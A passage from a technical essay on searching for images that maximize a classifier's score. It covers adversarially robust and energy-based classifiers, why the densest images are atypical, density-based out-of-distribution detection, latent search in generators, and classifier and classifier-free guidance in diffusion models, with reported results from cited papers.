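The classifier behind these pictures was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so a search can get better images from a less accurate classifier. A robust classifier can also learn the wrong features. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust network to tell horses from zebras, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and changing a zebra image to raise its horse score did not produce a plausible horse. Small changes to an image can't remove a feature as large and visible as blue sky, so adversarial training does not stop the network from relying on it.

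Fort and Whitaker got recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP models by optimizing several resolutions at once. They suggest that robustness and the ability to generate images may be connected. They don't have a full theory of why their method avoids adversarial patterns, and the quality of the pictures varied between runs and prompts.

### Classifiers trained as energy-based models

Because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, ordinary training leaves the overall level of the scores for an image undetermined. A joint energy-based model (JEM) uses that level to represent how likely the image is:

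p(x, y) = e^(score of class y) / Z

p(x) = Σ e^(score of each class) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for images, but it doesn't depend on x, so a search over x doesn't need it. Energy is the negative of the score, so likely images have low energy. If the model were accurate, maximizing the raw score of a class would maximize the joint density p(x, y). Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a model of this density would be harder to fool.

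Training has to raise the scores of real images and lower those of images the model generates. Early versions generated these images by following the gradient with added noise, which was unstable and worked only on small pictures. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, replaced this with an adversarial search that starts from unrelated photographs and changes them to raise the model's estimate of p(x). The network then learns to distinguish the results from real training images, while ordinary adversarial training keeps its labels robust. This resembles the extra class for fooling images, except that the search runs continually against the current network.

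The table gives their ImageNet results at a resolution of 256 × 256. "Under attack" means changes of up to a distance of 3.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training only | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50, with energy training, 15 search steps | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, with energy training, 30 search steps | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 |
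| ConvNeXt-Large, adversarial training only | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, with energy training, 110 search steps | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.3 |

With ResNet-50, longer searches during training gave better images but a less accurate classifier. ConvNeXt-Large lost less accuracy. Its large gain in accuracy under attack is partly misleading, because the starting network had been trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel rather than the total distance from the original image.

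An FID of 3.29 is slightly better than the 3.60 of LDM-4-G, a well-known diffusion model, but the best dedicated generator in the same comparison reached 1.73. Images generated from a classifier's gradient were far behind those from dedicated generators in 2019 and are now competitive with those from several of them.

Yin and colleagues also compared their model with RATIO, an earlier method that combines adversarial training with training for low confidence on unrelated images. They altered photographs to look like another class until each model's confidence in that class was about 89%. Measured against real images of the target class, the RATIO images had an FID of 43.2 and the new model's images had an FID of 25.5, so the new model's images were closer to real ones at the same confidence.

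However, the new model doesn't learn a full density. Yin and colleagues prove that with perfect training, p(x) would be the same for every real image, common or rare. For these images, the score of a class would then equal the logarithm of its ordinary class probability. Maximizing the score would keep a search near real data but favor images whose class is unmistakable over typical ones. The trained model was also generally worse than RATIO at detecting out-of-distribution images, and it was overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

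Jiang and colleagues gave more weight to robustness. Their method reduces the difference in energy between real images and their adversarial versions. On CIFAR-10 it reached 90.4% accuracy, 66.1% under AutoAttack, and an FID of 27.4. Yin and colleagues got an FID of 9.1 on the same dataset, but the two groups limited their attacks differently, so their robustness figures aren't comparable. Robustness alone doesn't make a classifier a good image generator. When Jiang and colleagues removed the energy terms from one version, leaving only adversarial training, its FID rose from 39.7 to 173.5 and its training collapsed after 41 passes through the data.

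### Changes that people respond to

FID still depends on a network's responses, so it can't establish what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to change a network's answer, then asked 119 online participants what the pictures showed. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200, then chose among nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

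The changes came from an ordinary ResNet-50 and three versions adversarially trained with radii of 1, 3 and 10. The main tests allowed changes up to a distance of 30. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a picture, shifts each value by about 20 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, which can be visible. The median distance between two different photographs is much larger, at about 132.

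The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* describes a control test with changes of the same sizes in random directions. People's recognition held up until the size reached about 30. Changes designed with the ordinary network also had little effect on people. Changes of size 30 designed with the network trained at radius 3 led people to abandon the original category about 90% of the time. This result hardly depended on viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief glimpses alone don't explain it.

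Gaziv and colleagues also tried to make people see a chosen category. When changes to the image were limited to a distance of 30, people picked the target about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect. When the images started as random noise, the rate rose to 70%, although the pictures were often unconvincing for some categories. Participants had to choose one of nine animals and couldn't answer "none of these", so a picture could count as a success if it looked only slightly more like the target than like any other animal on the list.

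More robustness did not always help. The network trained at radius 3 changed people's answers with smaller alterations to the images than the networks trained at radius 1 or 10. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second robust network, so some changes between those sizes alter the network's answer but not a person's.

Gaziv and colleagues also cite earlier evidence from brain recordings that units in the deep layers of robust networks are about as sensitive to small changes as neurons in the corresponding part of the primate visual system. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the approach from people's answers to the activity of groups of neurons.

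Changing an image to raise an adversarially trained network's score often changes what people report seeing, while an equally large change that raises an ordinary network's score mostly does not. For someone optimizing an image, this is the best evidence that adversarial training improves the objective itself.

### Whether more computing power removes the errors

In 2018 the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether exploitable errors would last. Yudkowsky expected them to persist even with more computing power, while Christiano expected enough capacity and data to remove them. In 2024 the writer Zack M. Davis read the later work on robust networks as favouring Christiano's view.

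Some evidence supports that reading. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks resisted attack better, and in the artificial spheres problem studied by Gilmer and colleagues, unlimited training data removed the errors entirely. The experiments with people and the samples from energy-based classifiers also show that training can make a classifier's score follow much of what people recognize, so its errors need not look like static.

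This training has not eliminated the errors, even for tiny changes. The CIFAR-10 network that Jiang and colleagues trained still fails under attack on about a quarter of the photographs it otherwise gets right. The large ImageNet network that Yin and colleagues trained fails on a similar share when the changes average about two brightness steps per value. On a smaller set of 100 ImageNet classes, a network trained with Jiang and colleagues' method classified 63.0% of pictures correctly when they were unaltered and 32.4% under attack.

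More computation alone has had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues estimated the computation used by two earlier methods that add artificial images to the CIFAR-10 training set. One used 100 million images and about 719,000 hours on a single graphics processor. The other used a million images from a better generator and about 1,400 hours. Both reached 63.4% accuracy under attack. Their own method reached 66.3% in 67 hours without any added images. The quality of the data and the training objective mattered more than a roughly 500-fold difference in computation. This doesn't settle the 2018 disagreement, because Christiano was describing what he expected with sufficient capacity and data, and nobody knows how much is sufficient.

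A deeper objection to Davis's reading is that capacity and data can solve only the problem the trainer has specified. Adversarial training requires the trainer to specify a set of allowed changes. Like the local guarantees for outlier detectors, it guarantees nothing once a search leaves that set. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for broader definitions of similarity than a limit on how much each pixel can change.

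Allowing larger changes to the images makes their original labels unreliable. Adversarial training assumes that an altered image keeps its label, which is safe when the change is too small to notice. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, people's answers changed about 90% of the time at a distance of 30. Training at that radius with the original labels would teach a network to label pictures as dogs when most people see something else. Someone would have to relabel such images in each round, as when calibrating a classifier on a search's own outputs.

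Yin and colleagues avoid that work by labelling images by whether they came from the training set or the search. Those labels are always correct, but they record whether an image is a real photograph, not whether a person would accept it as a member of the class, so training lowers the score of even a convincing picture of a dog if the search produced it.

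## Searching inside a generative model

Adversarial training changes the classifier. One can instead leave the classifier alone and use a generative model to keep the search near real images. People describe three different procedures in this way:

- density maximization, which looks for the image with the highest density under the generative model;
- sampling, which draws images from the model at random and maximizes nothing;
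- latent search, which adjusts the random numbers from which a generator builds an image, called latents, until the image gets a high classifier score.

Sampling returns images that resemble the training data, to the extent that the model has learned that data. Both kinds of search look for extremes, which can be strange even when the generative model is good.

### The densest point is not a typical sample

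In the earlier example with two classes on a line, maximizing the joint density led to the centre of class A, an ordinary member of the class. Images behave differently because they have so many dimensions. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, is densest at its centre, since the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2). But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, units from the centre, and 99% of them lie between 53.6 and 57.2.

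The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at 55.4 units, but there is almost no volume near the centre. Going from 27.7 units to 55.4 lowers the density by a factor of 10⁵⁰⁰. Over the same distance, the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹, or about 10⁹²⁴, which more than offsets the drop in density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a normal distribution centred on a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, yet no sample ever resembles it. They define typical inputs as those for which −ln p(x) is within a small margin ε of its average over the distribution, known as the entropy. For the standard normal distribution, this condition becomes

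½ |3,072 − r²| ≤ ε

It excludes points that are too close to the centre as well as points that are too far away.

### What the densest images and texts look like

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting with pure noise and gradually removing it. A common sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, sampled normally up to a chosen point and then stopped adding fresh noise. For normally distributed data, this would produce the image with the highest probability density among those compatible with the partly cleaned one. For real images the method is an approximation, but it found images with much higher density than ordinary sampling did. The table gives the average of −log₂ p(x) per pixel value, so lower numbers mean higher density. The numbers can be negative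 because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

| Training data | Ordinary samples | Densest samples found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.23 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

The high-density images were blank when the researchers stopped adding noise early, cartoon-like when they stopped later, and blurry when they stopped near the end. The training sets contained no cartoons. Blurring a real test photograph of a face always raised its density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 face pictures, density had a 97% correlation with how well each picture compressed. The researchers had blurred most of those pictures on purpose, which probably strengthened the correlation. In a later test on an ImageNet model, the highest correlation was 84%.

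Simple pictures can be rare and still have high densities, because density is probability divided by volume. Suppose most pictures come from one normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and one in a million comes from a second, centred elsewhere and with half the spread. The second peak is 2³⁰⁷²/10⁶, or about 10⁹¹⁹, times as high as the first, so a search for the densest picture ends there. Karczewski and colleagues give a similar explanation, linking density to the number of independent ways a picture can vary locally.

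This is a problem for Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to use the joint density p(y, x), at least if someone maximizes it. Raising the class probability from 0.5 to 1 adds one bit to the logarithm of the joint density. In the table, the gap between ordinary and dense faces is 5.02 bits for each of 196,608 values, or nearly a million bits. The image density p(x) would therefore dominate the search, and the result would be a very plain picture that might not belong to the class.

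Text generation has the same problem. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its words' probabilities. Each additional word lowers this product, which favours short texts. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable outputs of an English–German translation model, and for more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

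When the length is fixed, the most probable sequence is often repetitive. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But the roughly 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads together account for 8% of trials, while 100 heads practically never occurs. *Momentum Guidance* (2026) notes that text generators commonly reshape or truncate the distribution of next words to avoid degenerate or monotonous text. These methods still sample, but from an altered distribution.

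### Why an all-zero latent can give an ordinary face

Many image generators sample their latents from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where all the latents are zero. Sampling never comes near that point, yet a face generator can turn it into an ordinary-looking face.

This is possible because density depends on the coordinates in which one measures it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, apply the standard formula for an invertible function f:

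density of f(x) = density of x / |det J|

J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and |det J| is the factor by which f stretches volume there. Suppose a generator with a single latent z outputs e^z. The latent density is highest at z = 0, which gives an output of 1. But the output density is highest at about 0.37, which comes from z = −1, because the function squeezes negative latents closer together. Likewise, the latent with the highest density in an image generator need not produce the image with the highest density.

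The formula doesn't guarantee that the all-zero latent gives an ordinary picture. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) found that as the latents of a diffusion model shrink towards zero, the picture keeps its subject but loses detail. A small move towards zero, which makes the latent denser, also raised the density of the picture for 97% of the latents they tested with a CIFAR-10 model, and for all of them with a larger ImageNet model. Even so, the densest latent in these models can produce a recognizable, rather smooth picture instead of a blank one.

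### Density as a detector of foreign images

Nguyen and colleagues also suggested that users could discount a confident label when p(x) was low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether density can identify images unlike the training data. They mainly used Glow, a flow model that can compute densities exactly because it converts images into normally distributed latents with an invertible function.

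A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, gave much higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. House numbers averaged 2.39 bits per value and the new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46, where fewer bits mean higher density. Over a whole picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Pictures of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per value. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than house numbers.

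Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, because the two sets have roughly the same average pixel values but the house numbers vary less. Under the standard normal distribution, foreign data with the same centre and half the spread lie about 27.7 units from the centre, compared with 55.4 for the distribution's own samples, and their density is higher by an average of 0.54 bits per value. The paper's derivation used a simplified Glow and a crude local approximation, but it correctly predicted which foreign sets would have higher densities under an ImageNet model. It also correctly predicted that moving pixel values towards grey would raise the density.

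A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures that look like house numbers, even though it assigns them higher density than CIFAR-10 images. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues therefore replaced the density threshold with a test of typicality, which compares the average of −ln p(x) over a batch of inputs with the average over the training set and rejects the batch if the difference is large in either direction. The test caught several of the out-of-distribution datasets that the density threshold had missed, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another.

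Other researchers compare the density a model assigns to an image with that of a second model, or correct it for the image's complexity. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained models detect out-of-distribution inputs as well as or better than fully trained ones in most cases. According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the main fixes since 2018 still rely on one or a few numbers derived from the density.

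An optimizer can exploit a typicality test. Glow assigns a far higher density to a uniform grey picture than to a typical photograph, and a very low density to static. Because the density changes continuously as the grey picture fades into static, some picture in between must have the same density as a typical photograph. That picture would pass the test without depicting anything.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model would not be enough to identify outliers. An invertible change of coordinates can make the density uniform, so that every input has the same density and the typicality test accepts all of them. The inputs themselves have not changed, so density alone cannot determine which ones are outliers. That also requires knowledge about which differences between inputs matter.

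*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly concludes that a better density model can be worse at detecting foreign data. In the paper's example, the known data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the foreign data from one with mean 2. The most accurate density model of the known data peaks at 0, so its density falls equally on both sides. A badly wrong model that peaks far to the left would separate the two sets better, because its density falls steadily towards the foreign data. In the paper's tests, a diffusion transformer failed badly at detecting pictures of textures, though it did reasonably well with photographs of plants and animals.

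The paper also notes that the ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. The membership probability in the earlier example uses such ratios, so it has an advantage over a plain density threshold, but it still needs a good stand-in for "anything else".

Another option is to measure density over a classifier's features instead of over pixels. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) fitted a mixture of normal distributions to a classifier's features on CIFAR-100. Misclassified test photographs tended to have lower densities than correctly classified ones, whereas a generative model of the pixels hardly separated the two groups. The feature density also separated original photographs from adversarial ones, ranking a random pair correctly in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack and the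 network. Those attacks targeted only the classifier, so they don't show how well the method would work against a search that also optimized for high feature density.

A lower limit on pixel density would probably filter out optimized images that look like static. It might well accept the patterned fooling images, which are smooth and repetitive and so probably have high density. An upper limit would help exclude those, and feature density would add information that the pixels do not provide. None of these checks is safe to include in the objective, because the search would then favor images that pass the check without resembling real data.

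### Maximizing a classifier score over latents

Latent search uses the generative model differently. It doesn't compute a density, but considers only images that the generator can produce. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks*, used a generator that had learned to rebuild ImageNet pictures from 4,096 numbers, taken from a late layer of a network like AlexNet. These numbers, called the code, serve as the latents. The search keeps the weights of both networks fixed and repeats four steps:

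1. The generator turns the current code into an image.
2. The classifier computes the target class's score for that image.
3. The program traces the gradient of the score back through the classifier to the pixels, and then through the generator to the code.
4. The program moves the code a small step in the direction of the gradient, and returns any number that has left its usual range to the nearest limit.

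The resulting pictures were much more lifelike than those from gradient ascent on pixels. The generator removes most of the directions in which a search could move. A 227 × 227 colour picture has 154,587 values, but small changes to 4,096 latents can move it in at most 4,096 independent directions, or 2.6% of the total. This weakens the tiny pixel changes that the linear account of adversarial examples relies on. If the pixel gradient were spread evenly over all directions, only about 16% of its length would remain. The generator's pictures vary along the remaining directions, so following them tends to change shapes and colours.

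Restricting the search to a generator's outputs doesn't remove every error. In the spheres problem studied by Gilmer and colleagues, the classifier's errors lay on the data manifold, where even a perfect generator could reach them. A generator also can't correct a feature the classifier learned wrongly. For the classifier that seemed to associate horses with blue sky, a latent search could raise the horse score by adding a realistic sky.

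### When latents leave their usual range

Keeping latents at their usual distance from the centre does not stop a search from reaching very improbable ones. Suppose a generator has 3,072 standard normal latents, and the classifier's score rises steadily in one direction in latent space, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across random samples. Random sampling would produce a score of 10 or more about once in 10²³ draws. But a search that raises the score from 0 to 10 increases the distance from the centre only from 55.4 to about 56.3, which is within the normal range for samples.

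Fixing the distance at 55.4 does not solve this, because the search can still move around the sphere until the whole distance lies in the favoured direction. If that direction weights all the latents equally, the search ends with every latent equal to 1. Each latent has an ordinary value and the distance is exactly right, but the average latent is 1, when in nearly all samples it would be within about 0.05 of zero. The 2025 critique of detection methods argues more generally that a point can be typical by one measure and extreme by another, and that the choice of measure is partly arbitrary. For example, the all-zero latent is typical when measured by the average of its coordinates.

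The generator has learned only from ordinary latents, so it extrapolates elsewhere, as the classifier does. Karczewski and colleagues note that the networks inside a diffusion model are accurate only in the typical region, and that pushing the density too high or too low produces nonsense images. Their 2025 method steers each sample towards a chosen quantile of ordinary samples' densities, which controls the amount of detail while keeping the density within its usual range. It does not limit how far a sample moves in the direction a classifier prefers, since a sample can be extreme in that direction and still have an ordinary density.

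How well the generator has learned the data also matters. *Momentum Guidance* reports that flow-based image generators, a family that includes diffusion models, often produce blurry images with little fine detail when sampled without guidance. The paper takes this as a sign that the models have learned an oversmoothed version of the data distribution. If so, a latent search can move some way from real images without leaving the region where the generator normally works.

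### Lost variety

Latent search also produces less variety than the class contains. Different starting points can lead to different pictures, but each run climbs towards a peak of the score and passes over the many ordinary members of the class that score lower. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2017) set out to correct this in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. Their update has three parts:

new code = old code + ε₁ × gradient of ln p(code) + ε₂ × gradient of ln p(class | image) + noise of size ε₃

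The first gradient moves the code towards more typical codes. It comes from a network trained to remove noise from codes, because the network's corrections point approximately along the gradient of the log density. The second gradient moves the code towards the chosen class, and the noise added during the search keeps it from settling at a single peak.

With small steps and the right balance between the three parts, this update draws samples from the joint distribution of codes and classes, restricted to the chosen class, rather than maximizing anything. In the example on a line, ascent on the joint density always ends at x = 2, while the noisy version would produce values spread around 2, like the members of class A. The researchers tuned the multipliers separately, so their results are not exact samples, but both quality and variety improved over the 2016 method.

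Guided diffusion models use similar components and can also lose variety. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Handke and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidance of constant strength can reduce diversity and encourage memorization. It also describes newer methods that follow several sampling paths and keep the ones that a reward model rates highest. These methods can select an unusual sample, but they don't push the latents along a gradient to regions that sampling would almost never reach.

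### The cost for new kinds of image

A generative model learns what past data looked like. A picture of static and a picture of a recent invention can both be absent from the training data, and nothing in that data teaches the model to rank the invention above the static. When someone searches for a chair unlike any existing chair, the generator therefore makes useful new designs hard to reach, along with nonsense.

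A latent search can find images outside the generator's training classes. The 2016 generator was trained on ImageNet, but it also produced recognizable scenes for a classifier trained on photographs of places. Generators can recombine familiar shapes and textures in new ways. If the target requires unfamiliar shapes or textures, the search will instead return the nearest thing the generator can make, provided the classifier gives it a high score.

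Density thresholds can also penalize familiar things. Karczewski and colleagues found that pictures of foxes and whistles have clearly different densities under an ImageNet model, so a single threshold would treat the two classes differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If the collection has as many cats as dogs, each dog breed is about 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that tracks breeds would rate nearly every dog as more unusual than any cat.

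The same paper measured this kind of drawback for outlier exposure. The method improved detection of most foreign sets but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the classifier should still have recognized.

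## Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model builds an image in many small steps, and guidance adds a push from a classifier to each step. It is a middle ground between sampling from a generative model and searching its latents for a high classifier score. A version of guidance without a separate classifier is now the standard way to make image generators follow a text prompt.

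### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, developers mix each training image x₀ with random noise ε:

x = a x₀ + √(1 − a²) ε

At a = 1 the mixture is the original image, and at a = 0 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the noise level, and learns to predict ε. (Some models predict the clean image instead, and either prediction can be converted into the other.) The best possible prediction of the noise also gives a gradient:

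gradient of log p(x) = −(predicted noise) / √(1 − a²)

Here p(x) is the density of noisy images at the current noise level. Papers on diffusion call this gradient the "score", but it is not a classifier score.

Generation starts from pure noise and increases *a* in steps. At each step, the usual sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with a mean μ computed from the network's prediction and a small variance Σ. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 steps for most of their ImageNet images. They also used DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise, with as few as 25 steps.

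### Adding the classifier's gradient

By Bayes' rule, the density of images in class y is p(x) p(y|x) / p(y). The last term doesn't depend on x, so it disappears when one takes the gradient of the logarithm:

gradient of log p(x|y) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(y|x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and a classifier supplies the second. Classifier guidance multiplies the second term by a guidance strength w:

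guided gradient = gradient of log p(x) + w × gradient of log p(y|x)

Classifier guidance shifts the mean of each sampling step from μ to μ + wΣg, where g is the classifier's gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol derived this shift by treating the classifier's log probability as linear over the short distance of one step, an approximation that improves as the steps get smaller.

These densities all refer to noisy images, so the classifier has to estimate the probability that a noisy image came from an image of class y. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on images with the same kinds of noise used to train the diffusion model, and gave it the noise level as an input.

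The earlier example with two classes on a line shows what happens when the classifier is trained only on clean inputs. At a = 0.1, the classes have centres at 0.2 and −0.2 and still have variance 1, so they overlap almost completely. The correct probability of A is σ(0.4x), but this classifier would still return σ(4x). Its push towards A would be about 90 times too weak at x = 2, where it would give A a probability of almost 1, and about 14 times too strong at x = −2. With images, the classifier would also receive static unlike anything in its training data.

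### Strengths of 1 and 10

Dhariwal and Nichol first guided a diffusion model trained without class labels. At a guidance strength of 1, the classifier assigned the generated images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class. At a strength of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the corgis were recognizable. The table gives their results on ImageNet at 256 × 256. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones, so low recall means low variety.

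| Diffusion model | Strength | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.2 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.9 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.6 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.1 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

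If the diffusion model and the classifier had both been exact and the steps small enough, a strength of 1 would have been correct for the model trained without labels. The poor result at that strength means that something in the system was inaccurate, and the higher strength partly made up for it. The model trained with labels was already conditioned on the class, so guidance at strength 1 gave the class a total weight of 2. This model's FID was best at strength 1 and twice as high at 10, while its Inception Score kept rising. The rising score is weak evidence that the extra strength was worthwhile, because guidance itself raises a classifier's confidence.

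Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without getting adversarial examples. The near-100% probabilities don't support this claim, because they came from the same classifier that steered the samples. The recognizable pictures and the fall in FID from 33.0 to 12.0 are better evidence. The best guided model's results were among the leading ones in 2021, with a lower FID than BigGAN-deep (4.59 against 6.95) and almost twice its recall.

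### The distribution that guidance aims at

Multiplying the gradient of log p(y|x) by w gives the gradient of log p(y|x)^w. Guidance therefore seems to aim at a distribution proportional to

p(x) p(y|x)^w

This is a tilted distribution, meaning it reweights the original p(x) in favour of inputs the classifier rates highly. It maximizes w times the average log probability of the class, minus the KL divergence from p(x). As w grows, the distribution concentrates on the inputs with the highest class probability.

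In the two-class example, w = 1 gives class A exactly, because p(x) p(A|x) is half the density of A. At higher strengths, the peak of the target is where

x − 2 = 4(w − 1) / (1 + e^(4x))

At w = 1,000, the peak is at about 2.34, so increasing the strength a thousandfold has moved it by only a third of a unit. At the centre of A, the classifier's probability for A is already 0.9997, and its logarithm is −0.0003. Even when that logarithm is multiplied by 1,000, moving further out can add at most about 0.34 to the log density, and leaving the region where A's members are soon lowers the log density by more than that.

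The raw score has no such ceiling. Suppose one weights the same p(x) by exp(2 × raw score), which is e^(8x) in this example. Multiplying a normal density of variance 1 by e^(8x) raises its mean by 8 and leaves its shape unchanged. A's mean moves from 2 to 10, far from any real data, and B's share of the total shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁴. With a weight of 1,000 instead of 2, A's mean would be 4,002. The prior and the classifier are exact in both cases, so whether a search stays near real data depends on the steering signal as well as the quality of the generative model.

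The ceiling only helps if ordinary members of the class already have probabilities near 1. Suppose a typical photograph of one dog breed gets a probability of 0.5 because it could also show a similar breed. At w = 1,000, raising that probability to 1 adds 693 to the log density, enough to offset a drop in p(x) by a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

### Why the sampler misses its target

Sampling from the tilted distribution requires its gradient at every noise level, which means tilting the distribution of clean images first and then adding noise. Guidance adds noise first and then tilts the noisy distribution, which generally gives a different result. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) worked out where guided samples end up.

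In the simplest case studied by Chidambaram and colleagues, two classes occupy separate intervals. The classifier gives every member of the chosen class a probability of exactly 1, so the tilted distribution is the same for every positive w, and stronger guidance should change nothing. But the researchers proved that strongly guided samples crowd towards the end of the interval furthest from the other class. Noise makes the classes overlap, and inputs further from the other class are then more likely to belong to the chosen one. The samples become extreme and nearly identical, although neither the classifier nor the density favours that end for clean inputs.

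The effect is large in the example with two normal classes. With a deterministic sampler and exact gradients, a point moves according to

dx/da = 2 + 4(w − 1) / (1 + e^(4ax))

as a rises from 0 to 1. The 2 carries the point along with the centre of class A, and the rest comes from guidance above a strength of 1. The table compares the peak of the target with the place where a point ends up if it starts at 0, the middle of the noise.

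| Strength w | Peak of the target | End of the guided path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.34 | 31 |

At a strength of 1,000, the point covers more than 90% of the distance while a is below 0.04, when the input is almost pure noise. The classifier's prediction is still uncertain then, so its log probability has not levelled off and its gradient is large. The later steps of this sampler preserve the point's distance from the centre of A, so the overshoot remains. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for classes centred at 1 and −1, the distance grows at least in proportion to √w. The ceiling on the log probability still has some effect, because weighting by the raw score instead moves the target in proportion to w.

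A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step should overshoot much less here. Its steps pull the point towards the centre of the class, so a displacement from a = 0.05 shrinks to a twentieth of its size by the end. Chidambaram and colleagues note that Bradley and Nakkiran also found a difference between the two kinds of sampler in another example.

### Small errors in the learned gradient

With exact gradients, the final samples in the interval example lie within the data's range, though at its edge. Strong guidance first carries a point beyond the interval, and the diffusion model's gradient pulls it back as the noise decreases. This correction depends on the gradient being accurate in a region that noisy training images rarely reach.

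Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a case in which a model with low training error still lets guidance push points outside both classes. The classes fill the intervals from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1. The learned gradients are perfect up to some point R beyond the data, and past R they equal −x, the gradient for pure noise. Training measures the average error on noisy data, which seldom go past R, so that error can be as small as one likes. But once a guided point reaches R, the terms in its update cancel out, and the point stays there until sampling ends.

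The theorem shows that a model with a tiny average error can fail in this way, but not that every such model will. Its constants are also far from practical values. In the construction, R is about ln(w)/32, which lies beyond the data only for strengths w above roughly 6 × 10²⁷. Chidambaram and colleagues say they did not try to find the smallest strength for which their proofs hold.

Their experiments used ordinary strengths. With handwritten digits, moderate guidance moved samples steadily towards the chosen digit, while stronger guidance made them overshoot and swing back. The digits looked best at a classifier weight of 4, the highest tested that didn't cause this swing. On ImageNet the swing did not appear, so they looked for pixel values outside the permitted range instead. Tigers and peacocks came out best at a strength of 5, the highest tested without such values, but 5 was too high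 for killer whales and porcupines. For basketballs, this measure did not rise consistently with strength, and the pictures were poor throughout. A useful limit on strength therefore differs between classes, and this way of finding it is unreliable.

### Guidance without a separate classifier

Ho and Salimans removed the classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one network both with and without the class label, so that it could estimate the gradient of log p(x|y) as well as that of log p(x). By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the gradient of log p(y|x), which gives

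guided gradient = gradient of log p(x) + w × [gradient of log p(x|y) − gradient of log p(x)]

At w = 1, this is ordinary sampling from the class. A text prompt can take the place of the label.

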